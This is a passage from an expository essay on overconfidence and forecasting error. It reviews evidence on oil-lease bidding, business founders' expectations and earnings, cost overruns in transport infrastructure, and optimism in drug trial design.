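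### An error that every bidder shared

The sales up to 1970 support the view that the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, but that experienced companies often allow for this and still profit. In the sales of 1980 to 1982, by contrast, winners paid an average of $16.9 million per tract and lost $12.3 million of it, even before oil prices fell. Haile and colleagues attribute the high bids largely to a belief that oil prices, which had just risen steeply, would keep rising.

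By then, the industry had known about the winner's curse for a decade. But the usual practice of lowering bids to allow for it does not protect companies from a mistaken forecast that they all share.

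## Business founders: surveys, returns and field experiments

Most founders start only one or two businesses, while oil companies bid on many tracts, so founders have little chance to learn how much to discount their own expectations. But researchers can ask founders what they expect instead of inferring it from bids, as they do with oil companies.

### What founders said about their chances

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About 64% had started their firm and 30% had bought theirs. The median owner worked at least 60 hours a week, so most had good reason to think about their prospects. The owners gave the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

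Of these owners, 81% gave their own business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and 33% gave it 10 in 10. Only 39% gave similar businesses at least 7 in 10. The average was 8.1 in 10 for their own business and 5.9 in 10 for similar ones.

Cooper and colleagues compared these answers with studies in which 50–71% of businesses had closed or changed hands after about five years. Many closures are not failures, so the comparison probably overstates the owners' error. At Hogarth and Karelaia's failure rate of one in three, owners who put their chances at 81% would succeed about 67% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different firms and the survey did not define success.

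Owners may also be reasonable to rate their own odds above those of similar businesses. Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, point out that researchers see people enter a market but not the information that persuaded them. Suppose 59% of business ideas would succeed, and everyone with an idea does market research that is right 75% of the time. People who get a favourable answer should put their chances at 81%, and the others may stay out. Entrants would then give the same averages as the owners in the survey without being biased. But for this explanation to hold, 81% of entrants would have to succeed, and no market research could justify the certainty of the third of owners who saw no chance of failure.

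Nine factors, including education, experience and starting capital, explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves. This counts against the rational explanation that their confidence came from good information, because better-prepared owners should then have been more confident. However, the research linking those factors to success was patchy.

### The trouble with asking afterwards

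The owners had been in business for a median of 12 months when they answered, so the survey probably missed firms that had closed within a few months, and many of those who answered had already seen some results. Those results seem to have had little effect on their optimism, since owners who had just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

A more serious problem is that people tend to exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it. Cooper and colleagues think this explains much of the optimism they found. If so, much of the owners' confidence resulted from entering and could not have caused it. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, trace some overconfidence to the decision itself, because people distort new information while making up their minds. Even a survey on the day of entry might therefore be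 too late to measure how confident owners were before they began deciding.

Researchers also cannot rely on founders' memories of how confident they were. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An Investigation of Hindsight Bias in Nascent Venture Activity*, found that people who had tried and failed to start a business remembered giving themselves lower odds of success than they had stated at the time.

The 1985 survey also left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it. Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007), in *I think I can, I think I can*, used surveys from 18 countries that included people who were not founders. People who believed they had the skills to start a business were much more likely to be starting one. In countries where this confidence was more common, new businesses had lower estimated chances of survival.

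Koellinger and colleagues suggest that some countries have more start-ups because their people are more confident, or overconfident. But a comparison of 18 countries cannot show that the confident founders are the ones who fail. Where opening a shop is cheap and easy, more people may reasonably feel able to do it, and more may open one and soon close it.

### Following the same people over time

Studies that follow people from before they start a business give stronger evidence that optimists become founders than that their businesses fail. In *Entrepreneurship: Cause and Consequence of Financial Optimism*, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014) used an annual British survey of the same households. People said whether they expected their finances to improve, and a year later they said whether they had. Employees who later became self-employed had been too optimistic more often than those who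 never did, and they became even more optimistic after the switch. Optimism therefore predicted entry, but entry also seems to have increased optimism. The forecasts were about people's finances in general, so they measure an optimistic disposition rather than high expectations for a particular venture.

In *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2019), the same researchers compared business owners by how optimistic they had been as employees. Those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism. This is consistent with optimists starting businesses that more realistic people would reject. However, low earnings are not the same as failure, and optimists may differ from other owners in ways the survey did not record.

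In Hogarth and Karelaia's model, successful entrants are more confident on average than those who fail, because confidence partly reflects skill. So a study that found that the most confident founders did best would not show that founders in general judge their chances correctly.

In a representative survey of French founders, *Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship* (Hebert, 2021) found that 21% had been too optimistic about their firm's development and hiring, and 36% had been too pessimistic. Both groups revised their forecasts in the right direction, and their errors became less frequent. Founders whose firms closed early may be under-represented in such comparisons, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all founders are optimists. A founder who hires more people than planned can still have been too sure that the business would survive.

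### What founders earn

If founders tend to overestimate their businesses, many should earn less than they could have elsewhere. Hamilton (2000), in *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?*, compared self-employed Americans with employees. After ten years in business, the median self-employed person earned 35% less than he would have in a paid job held for the same time. The difference was not due to less able employees moving into self-employment.

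*The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2002) found that owners' investments in private firms returned no more than the stock market, although many owners had put much of their wealth into a single firm and so took far more risk. One possible explanation the paper offers is that owners overestimated their firms' chances of survival. Owners may also value independence, or like a small chance of a very large gain.

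Self-employed people also underreport their income. Hurst, Li and Pugsley (2014) put the shortfall in American household surveys at about 25%. If the same shortfall applied to Hamilton's figures, the gap would shrink from 35% to about 13%. Many owners are also not trying to earn as much as possible. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, cite a 2016 census survey in which only 40% of business owners were aiming for profit and growth.

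Founders backed by venture capital earn more on average, but their earnings vary much more. Hall and Woodward (2010) found that these founders received an average of $5.8 million when their company was sold or went public, but almost three-quarters received nothing. They calculated that, for someone with ordinary attitudes to risk, this gamble was worth barely more than a salaried job. Such low returns are consistent with optimism, but they do not show what founders believed.

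### Entry as an experiment

Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that the low earnings are misleading because founders can give up. Suppose 100 people start a business each year. Ninety-five of them earn $20,000 a year less than in their old jobs and go back after a year. The other five earn $60,000 a year more and keep their businesses for ten years. A survey in any one year would include 95 people in bad businesses and 50 in good ones. The median founder would be earning $20,000 less than in a job, and 95% of attempts would fail. Yet founders would gain an average of $11,000 per attempt, so they need not have misjudged the odds.

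Manso followed Americans through their careers and found that those who had tried self-employment earned no less over their lifetimes than similar people who had not. Those who soon gave it up typically returned to paid work without a lasting loss of pay. *How Too Much Confidence Can Benefit Entrepreneurs* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2018) describes a computational model that also treats entry and exit as a matter of learning. The model's creators argue that researchers have blamed personal bias for too many of the mistakes founders make.

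The argument explains why people try, but not why some stay for ten years at lower pay. A founder loses little money on an experiment only if they recognise a bad result and stop, and founders who keep expecting next month to be better may carry on for years.

### Reminders of past errors

Yang and colleagues tested whether founders learn from their forecasting errors. They followed about 1,000 firms in Utah from March 2021 to March 2022. The median firm was seven years old and had two employees. Each month, the owners reported their revenue and forecast its growth over the next four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the firms to three groups:

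1. Owners in the control group recalled how far their last forecast had missed.
2. Owners in the "error reminder" group saw their last forecast, the actual growth and the difference.
3. Owners in the "scientific learning" group saw the same reminder and were also prompted to explain what made their business different and what would have to be true for their plans to work. The next month, the researchers asked whether they had tested any of this.

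In the control group, the median forecast of monthly growth was 5 percentage points too high, but the median owner remembered making no error. Experience helped little, since the error was still 4 points in firms at least seven years old. Owners were also overprecise, giving 80% ranges for growth that were far too narrow.

The 5-point figure may exaggerate the bias, because it is a median and small firms' revenue can jump. Suppose sales rise by 40% in one month out of three and fall by 5% in the other two. Average growth is 10%, so an owner who always forecasts 10% is right on average but too high in two months out of three. The researchers also used owners' growth targets as forecasts, although they found similar effects of the scientific learning programme among owners whose target matched their best guess.

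The reminders did not reduce overestimation. Yang and colleagues think that owners who could no longer forget their errors began to blame other things for them. They identified owners who blamed outside events for a shortfall even though the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast that month. These owners overestimated more than others in the group that received reminders, but not in the control group. This explanation is less certain than the finding that reminders failed, because only about 3% of the control group's responses met this strict definition.

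Paying for accurate forecasts may work better than reminders. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on internet businesses by Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues. In that experiment, reviewing past sales did not help, but rewards of up to $400 for accurate forecasts reduced bias. In Utah, however, a $5 bonus for accuracy did not noticeably change the effects of the reminders or of the scientific learning programme.

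The experiment does not establish the paper's more hopeful claim, that testing hypotheses reduces overestimation. The scientific learning programme as a whole raised overestimation by 2.3 points, though this effect faded over the year, and lowered overprecision by 3.4 points. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to test hypotheses without first developing them. To separate the two activities, they measured how much more each owner wrote about testing than about theory, and used random assignment to the programme to estimate the effect of this difference.

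Most of the programme's questions were about theory, so taking part probably lowered this measure while raising overestimation. The calculation would then show testing reducing overestimation, whatever its actual effect. The results fit this explanation. For each standard deviation of extra testing, the researchers report 2.25 points less overestimation and 3.34 points more overprecision. These figures are close to the programme's own effects with the signs reversed. The draft dates from November 2022, and Yang (2026) still lists it as a working paper.

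Overconfidence may help a firm survive. Yang and colleagues argue that overconfident owners work longer hours, which raises reported profits because the accounts do not count the owner's time as an expense. Under strong assumptions, they estimate that an extra hour of work leaves the median owner $70 worse off, although the owner expects to gain $3. Competition would not drive such owners out, because they bear the loss in their own time.

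### What others gain from optimistic founders

Founders whose excessive optimism hurts them may still benefit other people. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) consider people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Sensible people soon start copying the crowd, so their choices stop revealing anything new. Overconfident people give too much weight to their own information and act on it, so later people can learn from their choices.

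Suppose people are choosing in turn between a good and a bad site for a shop, and each has an impression that is right 60% of the time. Once one site leads by two choices, everyone who comes later should choose it too, whatever their own impression. The crowd then settles on the wrong site 31% of the time. If the first 51 people instead all trust their own impressions, and later arrivals know this and follow the majority, the later arrivals are wrong only about 7% of the time, but each of the 51 is wrong 40% of the time. In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people also fail more often, and a group does best with some of them but not too many.

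Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, studied whether overconfidence had a benefit in large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to stock options that a cautious person would have cashed in. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and the link was stronger in competitive industries. The link also held when they compared the same company under different chief executives.

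But a company that already plans to innovate may choose a bolder chief executive, and an executive who keeps stock options may have good private information. More patents also do not mean shareholders gained. The kind of overconfidence may also matter. Chwolka and Raith cite experiments by Holger Herz and colleagues in which overprecision reduced innovation.

The case for welcoming optimistic founders depends on who bears the losses from their mistakes. When a restaurant fails, most of the loss falls on the founder and the people who financed it, and some falls on employees and suppliers. Everyone else can learn from the attempt while losing little, and remains free to try something different. The lesson is worth less when many others have already failed in the same way, and it may come too late if the harm spreads to everyone. Australians, for example, learned how much damage rabbits could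 do after Thomas Austin released some there, but by then the rabbits had spread too widely to be removed.

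## Cost overruns in large infrastructure projects

Unlike most business founders, railway promoters usually spend other people's money. If the line costs twice the forecast, taxpayers cover the difference. Governments record both the forecast and the actual cost, so the size of the forecasting error is easier to establish than its cause.

### Flyvbjerg's record

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) compares the inflation-adjusted final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with their budgets at the time of the decision to build. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. About nine in ten projects went over budget, and forecasts did not improve over the 70 years of data.

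He also compares forecast and actual traffic for 208 projects. Rail lines carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast on average, while roads carried 9.5% more vehicles. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more to build than its promoters had forecast and earned about half the forecast revenue.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, extended the record to 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. The average cost overrun was 40% for rail, 24% for roads and 85% for dams. A few extreme cases pull these averages up, so a typical dam overran by less than 85%. In about 80% of cases, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. Denmark's Great Belt bridge was an exception, costing 45% more than forecast but bringing 90% more benefits.

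The researchers used every project for which they could find reliable figures, so neither set is a random sample. They believe the true record is worse, because managers of badly run projects have reason to keep their figures private.

### Stated costs and believed costs

Flyvbjerg argues that governments approve the projects that look best on paper, which tend to be the ones whose promoters have understated costs and overstated benefits the most. These projects then have the largest overruns, a pattern he calls "survival of the un-fittest".

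He considers three possible causes and, by elimination, settles on strategic misrepresentation. He rejects honest technical error because such errors would scatter around zero and forecasters would have reduced them over time. He also doubts that optimism is the main cause, since a whole profession is unlikely to have fooled itself for 70 years.

Interviews support him. A British planner told researchers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs," but said it was hard to tell politicians, who knew that a high figure would reduce their chances of national funding. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) recounts a similar American case from the work of the planning scholar Martin Wachs. A planner repeatedly raised the passenger forecast and lowered the cost forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project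 disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts.

Funding decisions can favour applicants who deliberately understate costs, rather than those who are optimistic about them. Suppose two towns each privately expect a tram line to cost £500 million. One applies for national funding with that figure, and the other claims that its line will cost £350 million. If the ministry funds the line with the lower stated cost, it selects the town that was willing to understate it. Better information would not have changed that town's application, but a penalty for false forecasts might have.

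The interviews establish that some planners misrepresent costs, but not how many do so or how much of the average overrun results from it.

### What selection alone could produce

Flyvbjerg's two arguments against honest error as the cause of cost overruns are inconclusive. Projects are more likely to be approved when their forecasts are too favourable, so forecasts can be unbiased across all proposals but still too favourable among approved projects. This effect persists as long as forecasts are noisy, no matter how experienced the forecasters are.

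Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large it could be. They used 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021, and ran a simulation with four steps:

1. They treated each project's published costs and benefits as the true figures.
2. They applied random errors to these figures to produce forecasts that were right on average.
3. They chose the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.
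4. They compared the forecasts for those 100 projects with the true figures.

When the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average. When it was 50%, they cost about 30% more. In another version, where the standard deviation was 40% and one project in ten was chosen, the average overrun was almost 40%. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite a survey of 21 studies in which average overruns ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce average overruns of the size usually found.

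The simulation's simplifications affect its estimate of overruns in opposite directions. Real governments do not choose by the forecast ratio alone, so the simulation overstates the effect of selection. But the published figures already contained errors, so true costs and benefits probably varied less from project to project than the simulation assumed. That would lead it to understate the effect, because selection produces larger overruns when projects are more alike.

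Selection explains the average overrun better than it explains how common overruns are. A rough calculation, assuming errors follow a bell curve, suggests that selection of this strength would put about two-thirds of the chosen projects over budget. In Flyvbjerg's sample of 258 projects, 86% went over budget. Selection would have to be much harsher, or the projects much more alike, to produce that share.

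Road traffic forecasts were slightly too low on average, although half missed by more than 20%. This is puzzling because selection, optimism and exaggeration should all have made them too high. One possible explanation is that the forecasts had little influence on which roads governments built.

The simulation also casts doubt on the phrase "survival of the un-fittest". Even with large errors, the chosen projects had a much better true ratio of benefits to costs than the average candidate. The most exaggerated proposal is chosen only if the projects are otherwise similar, or if the promoters of bad projects exaggerate much more than others.

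Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens and argue only that an average overrun cannot prove it. Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that selection could bias their sample "even if the estimations themselves are honest and balanced", but still conclude that the main problem is bias in the estimates.

### Changes of scope and the choice of baseline

In 2018, the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news". They argued that he should have compared final costs with the budget set when the construction contract was signed, instead of the earlier budget the government used when it decided to build. They attributed overruns mainly to complexity and changes in a project's scope.

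Suppose a city approves a two-lane road for £100 million, later adds two more lanes, and pays £180 million. The overrun is 80% whatever the reason for the extra lanes. If they are worth £80 million, the city has lost nothing. But if the road always needed four lanes and the planners left two out to get it approved, the original figure was misleading.

Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging how well the builder performed, but the earlier budget is the right one for judging whether the government knew what it was agreeing to pay. They also cited one of Love's own studies, which measured overruns from the contract budget and still found them in 55 of 58 Australian projects.

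Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that scope changes are only the immediate cause of an overrun. They argued that the root cause is that planners underestimate such changes in project after project, through either psychological or political bias. This part of their reply is weaker. To rule out honest error, they repeat the claim that it would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, but this need not hold for projects that a government has selected based on their forecasts.

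### Swedish projects from first plan to completion

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, shows that the size of a measured overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. Sweden revises its twelve-year transport plan every four years, and a project in the plan is supposed to pass several decision points before construction begins. Eliasson tracked 292 projects that entered the plan in 2010 or later. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between first inclusion in the plan and being ready to start, while costs rose by only 7% from the go-ahead to completion.

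These averages give a small road as much weight as a large railway. Among projects that went from "ready for construction" in one plan to "under construction" in the next, costs rose by an average of 14%, or 33% when Eliasson weighted projects by cost. Large projects may therefore still have serious overruns after the go-ahead. Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and carries out the projects.

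A minority of projects caused most of the cost increase during planning. Costs rose by 20% or less in half of the projects and by less than 50% in three-quarters, so costs in the remaining quarter must have more than doubled on average. The most common change was close to zero, which suggests that early estimates give a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost.

A project's most likely cost can be well below its average cost. Suppose that seven out of ten roads cost £100 million and the other three run into bad ground and cost £200 million. If nobody can tell in advance which roads will hit bad ground, the most likely cost of each is £100 million, but the average is £130 million. An estimator who always writes down £100 million will be right seven times out of ten, and the average overrun will still be 30%. This can happen without deceit or selection, and without any optimism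 beyond leaving unlikely problems out of the estimate.

Eliasson thinks especially optimistic people are probably more likely than others to become project managers, lobbyists and proposers of ideas, but he offers no data on this selection effect. He concludes that nobody knows how much optimism contributes to overruns.

### How early commitment turns an error into a loss

A wrong early estimate does little harm if the government can still cancel the project when it gets a better one. Suppose that each of the ten roads would bring benefits of £130 million, and that planning costs £5 million per road and reveals which three will cost £200 million. If the government cancels those three, it gains £30 million on each of the other seven, which leaves it £160 million better off after paying for all the planning. If it starts with the same early estimates but builds all ten, it loses the £50 million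 it spent on planning, because benefits and construction costs are both £1.3 billion.

In practice, Sweden rarely cancels a planned infrastructure project. A new plan usually drops at most a few of the previous plan's projects, and often none. Voters regard a listed project as a promise, and towns may already have planned housing around it. Officials are also reluctant to abandon a project they have worked on for years.

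The first listing is therefore often the real decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also acknowledge that this decision often comes well before the formal one. This partly explains why the two sides report such different overruns. Swedish overruns are larger than Flyvbjerg's averages for transport when measured from the first listing, but much smaller when measured from the formal go-ahead.

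Commitment can also raise costs. If everyone knows that a railway will go ahead, a municipality whose consent it needs can demand a more expensive station. Managers have less reason to look for a cheaper design, and promoters have a stronger incentive to understate the cost at the start because the true figure will emerge too late to stop the project.

*Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills) describes a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns. Their costs rose by an average of about 350% before construction and about 45% during it. The first estimate for Oslo's opera house left out necessary changes to the surrounding roads, which later became a separate project that cost more than the opera house. The 12 projects were selected for their extreme overruns, so they do not show how common such omissions are.

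Eliasson recommends that governments investigate more projects than they can afford to build and drop the worst ones late in the process. He also suggests publishing a list of projects that narrowly missed a place in the plan. If the cost of a road in the plan then rises, everyone can see which project it is keeping out.

### Outside review and forecasts based on past projects

Norway has outside experts check cost estimates before the budget is approved. Eliasson cites research that found a sharp fall in overruns after this began, and Andalib and Mills report that Norwegian projects now come in slightly under budget on average. Andalib and Mills attribute this to the reviews and to the practice of estimating a low, a most likely and a high figure for each major cost. Estimating a range should help because it makes estimators consider the expensive cases. However, other research found that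 more competitive procurement also reduced overruns on Norwegian roads, so the reviews may not be the only cause.

Britain has relied more on reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects and largely ignores the details of the new one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, once worked on a school curriculum with a team that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight more years.

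Flyvbjerg's figures imply that planners of a British railway would need to add 40% to their cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to have a 90% chance. A line estimated at £4 billion would need a budget of £5.6 billion for an even chance, or £6.7 billion for a 90% chance.

Britain's Treasury made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. The share of British projects that finished within budget was 12% above the target, while the share of American projects, which did not use the method, was 17% below it. The 38% figure comes from an earlier Treasury review, and the government no longer holds the records of those projects, so researchers cannot easily check whether they were similar to the later ones.

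The fall also does not mean that projects became cheaper. A railway that costs £138 million after a forecast of £100 million is 38% over budget. If the planners had forecast £131 million, the same railway would be about 5% over budget for the same cost. The higher forecast might even raise the cost, since managers with a generous budget tend to spend it.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works against misrepresentation. According to Park, Kahneman thought it would if an independent agency applied it, because past results limit what a promoter can claim. Flyvbjerg expected it to help little where politics was the main cause. Promoters who know someone will add 40% to their figure can also start with a lower one.

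### Why a uniform addition does not improve the choice of projects

Adding the same percentage to every cost estimate leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a government can afford one of two railways that would bring equal benefits. Planners estimate that the first will cost £100 million and the second £110 million, but the true costs are £160 million and £115 million. Adding 40% raises the estimates to £140 million and £154 million. This reduces the overrun on the first railway from £60 million to £20 million, but the government still chooses it, even though it costs £45 million more than the second would have.

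Adding the same percentage to every estimate also suits most individual projects poorly. If Sweden added 60% to every early estimate, the total budget would be about right, but more than three-quarters of the projects would receive more than they needed, and the few whose costs tripled would still run out of money.

Adding to cost estimates can improve the choice between projects when the amount added differs by type of project. If railways usually exceed their estimates by more than roads do, adding more to the railway estimates makes the comparison fairer. Choosing better among similar railways requires finding out more about each one before committing to it.

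### When someone else assesses the project

Development banks such as the World Bank assess projects that governments propose, and later publish a review of the results. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, examined 574 transport projects financed by three such banks. Costs rose by about 11% on average, but traffic slightly exceeded forecasts, and economic returns were close to forecasts overall. Parra López attributes these relatively small errors to the separation of proposer and assessor and to the compulsory reviews, and concludes that larger errors elsewhere come more from misrepresentation than from optimism.

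The comparison cannot establish that. The banks finance few very complex projects, such as high-speed railways. They also review projects about a year after completion, so the "actual" return still depends largely on forecasts of future traffic. Most of the projects had forecast returns well above the required rate. If few proposals were close enough to that rate for an error to change whether they were approved, selection would have caused little overestimation in any case.

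The distribution of the errors provides more evidence about misrepresentation within the banks' own projects. Among World Bank roads with a forecast return less than two percentage points above the required rate, the later figure for the return was about 60% higher than forecast on average. Roads with a margin of more than 24 points fell slightly short of their forecasts. Honest but noisy forecasts would produce this pattern, because the highest ones are the most likely to be too high by chance. If the assessors had inflated forecasts for weak projects just enough to pass, the shortfalls should have been concentrated among roads with forecasts near the required rate.

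## Drug development: which candidates are taken forward

A drug company can test a candidate in stages and stop after any of them, whereas a government often learns what a railway will cost only after committing to build it. Each trial also shows the quality of the candidates the company kept, so researchers can use the results to check the company's previous decision.

### The stages and the odds

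In the United States, a new drug goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals.
2. If the results look promising, it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people.
3. Phase I trials test whether the drug is safe, usually in healthy volunteers.
4. Phase II trials test whether it works in a small number of patients.
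5. Phase III trials test whether it works in a large number of patients.
6. The company applies to sell the drug, and the FDA decides.

For each drug the FDA approves, about five enter human trials and 250 enter preclinical testing, according to *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005). The table gives two estimates of how many drugs get through each later stage. The first is from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), and the second is from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses records from the data company Citeline.

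| Stage | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Norstella, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 66% | 47% |
| Phase II to Phase III | 58% | 28% |
| Phase III to approval | 59% | 51% |
| Phase I to approval | 13.8% | 6.7% |

Much of the difference between the two periods' success rates comes from the method, so the rate did not actually halve. Wong and colleagues followed each drug's path and filled in missing steps, so a drug with records for Phases I and III counted as having passed Phase II. When they used the more common method, which counts only the steps on record, the same data gave an overall rate of 6.9%. Their stage rates multiply to 23%, higher than their overall rate of 13.8%, because they counted a drug still in a later trial as a success for the stages it had passed but left it out of the overall rate.

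Success rates have nonetheless fallen. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* puts the overall rate at 10.4% in 2014, and Norstella reports that the Phase I rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%. This is partly because companies increasingly measure biological signs of whether a drug is working, which lets them drop weak candidates sooner. A lower Phase I pass rate can therefore mean that companies have become stricter about which candidates they advance. The decline may have paused, since *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) found industry-wide success rates unchanged from the year before.

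### Why most candidates can fail without anyone being too optimistic

Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, set out how a company should decide whether to start human trials of a drug. Let p be the chance that the drug wins approval, V the net revenue it would then bring, and D the cost of the trials. The company should go ahead if pV − D > 0, which means p > D/V. If the trials cost $100 million and an approved drug would bring in $2 billion, the trials are worth running at any chance of approval above 5%. A company that tested only candidates just above that threshold would fail about 19 times out of 20 and still break even.

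The rule implies that companies should accept worse odds where the market is larger. Danzon and colleagues found this pattern across 13 disease areas. The correlation between the chance of approval and worldwide sales was −0.50 using 1991 sales and −0.64 using 2001 sales. Optimism could contribute if large markets attract more optimistic companies. Regulators may also demand more from the tenth drug for a disease than from the first.

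Some diseases are also harder to treat. In Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, drugs for blood disorders had a 19.1% chance of approval from Phase I, compared with 4.7% for cancer drugs and 4.5% for respiratory drugs. Respiratory drugs also had the lowest odds in Danzon and colleagues' data, which end in 2000.

According to *Pharmaceutical blockbusters* (2023), about 55% of approved drugs never earn back their development costs, and a few very successful ones pay for the rest. The arthritis drug Humira had revenues of $21 billion in 2022, roughly 14 times what the median drug earns in its whole time on the market.

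A company that drops a drug after Phase II avoids the cost of a Phase III trial. This option to stop makes long shots even more attractive, just as being able to return to paid work does for founders.

A high failure rate in Phase III does not by itself show that a company was overconfident, although failures there are more expensive than earlier ones and look more like bad judgement. Suppose that 20 out of 100 drugs work, and that Phase II trials pass 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Sixteen drugs that work and sixteen that don't then go on to Phase III, where half of them fail, which is not far from the real rate. A company that knows these figures will expect half to fail, while one that expects nearly all to succeed because their Phase II results looked good has not allowed for selection. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so researchers need to know what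 the company expected to tell whether it was overconfident.

### What investigators expected of their own trials

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) collected 740 lead investigators' forecasts of how their own newly registered trials would go, then waited for the results.

| Outcome | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Actual share |
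|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| Recruited as many patients as planned | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% |

By a standard measure, someone who answered 50% to every question would have been as accurate as the investigators about the results, and more accurate about recruitment and timing. But the investigators had some ability to tell which trials would succeed. When one trial succeeded and another did not, they had given the successful one the higher forecast about three-quarters of the time.

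Investigators had little to gain from misleading the researchers, so these answers are better evidence of what they believed than a budget written for a ministry. Selection could explain some of the optimism about results, since people run trials of the treatments they think most promising. It explains the error about timing less well, because investigators are unlikely to choose treatments based on how quickly they can finish testing them.

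The survey provides little evidence about drug companies. Companies were the sole sponsors of just 15 of the 104 trials with results, and only 17% of the investigators who received the survey answered it.

### The effects that trial designers assumed

Before a trial begins, its designers state how large an effect they expect, because this determines how many patients they need. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) compared these expectations with the results of 359 publicly sponsored Phase III cancer trials, which enrolled about 150,000 patients. The observed effect matched the expected effect in only 17% of the trials.

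The trials mostly measured effects by the hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or relapses under the new treatment divided by the rate under the comparison treatment. The observed ratio was typically 1.34 times the expected one in trials that gave a conclusive answer, and 1.86 times in inconclusive trials. If designers expected a new drug to cut the death rate by 40%, for example, the observed result would typically be a cut of about 20% in a conclusive trial and an increase of about 12% in an inconclusive one.

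Djulbegovic and colleagues concluded that optimism helps to cause inconclusive trials. Their comparison of inconclusive and conclusive trials exaggerates the role of optimism, because a trial is more likely to be inconclusive when the observed effect happens to be small. Inconclusive trials would therefore fall further short of the expected effect even if all the designers had been equally optimistic. But this cannot explain why conclusive trials also fell short.

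*Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, a later study by Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues of 108 similar trials from 2007 to 2017, found a smaller gap. The observed hazard ratio was typically 1.26 times the proposed one. In 77% of the trials, the protocol gave no reason for the proposed effect size.

Trial designers may not believe the effect sizes they state. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the expected effect, so a trial that assumes twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. An investigator who can recruit only 200 patients has a motive to state whatever effect makes 200 look sufficient. Benjamin and colleagues point out that an unrealistically large effect may therefore reflect a realistic view of how many patients can be recruited. A planner who understates the cost of a tram line to get it funded has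 a similar motive.

Limited evidence suggests that optimism does not come mainly from having a financial stake, since company trials seem to have smaller shortfalls than other trials. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, examined 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee approved between 2015 and 2018. Designers had overestimated the effect in 80% of them, but the typical error in the 15 company trials was close to zero. In *Treatment Success in Cancer*, 42% of company trials produced a statistically significant result, compared with 25% of publicly sponsored ones.

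Companies may be more careful because they stand to lose more money, they may have better data from earlier trials, or they may choose questions that are easier to answer favourably. *Treatment Success in Cancer* gives some reason for caution in reading company results. Investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80% of company trials, about twice the share with a significant result, and in 44% of publicly sponsored trials.

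The ethics committee did little to correct trial designers' expectations. It asked designers to justify their figures in only three of the 50 trials. Its comments brought the expected effect meaningfully closer to the result in only one trial, by correcting a calculation error.

### Forecasts of sales

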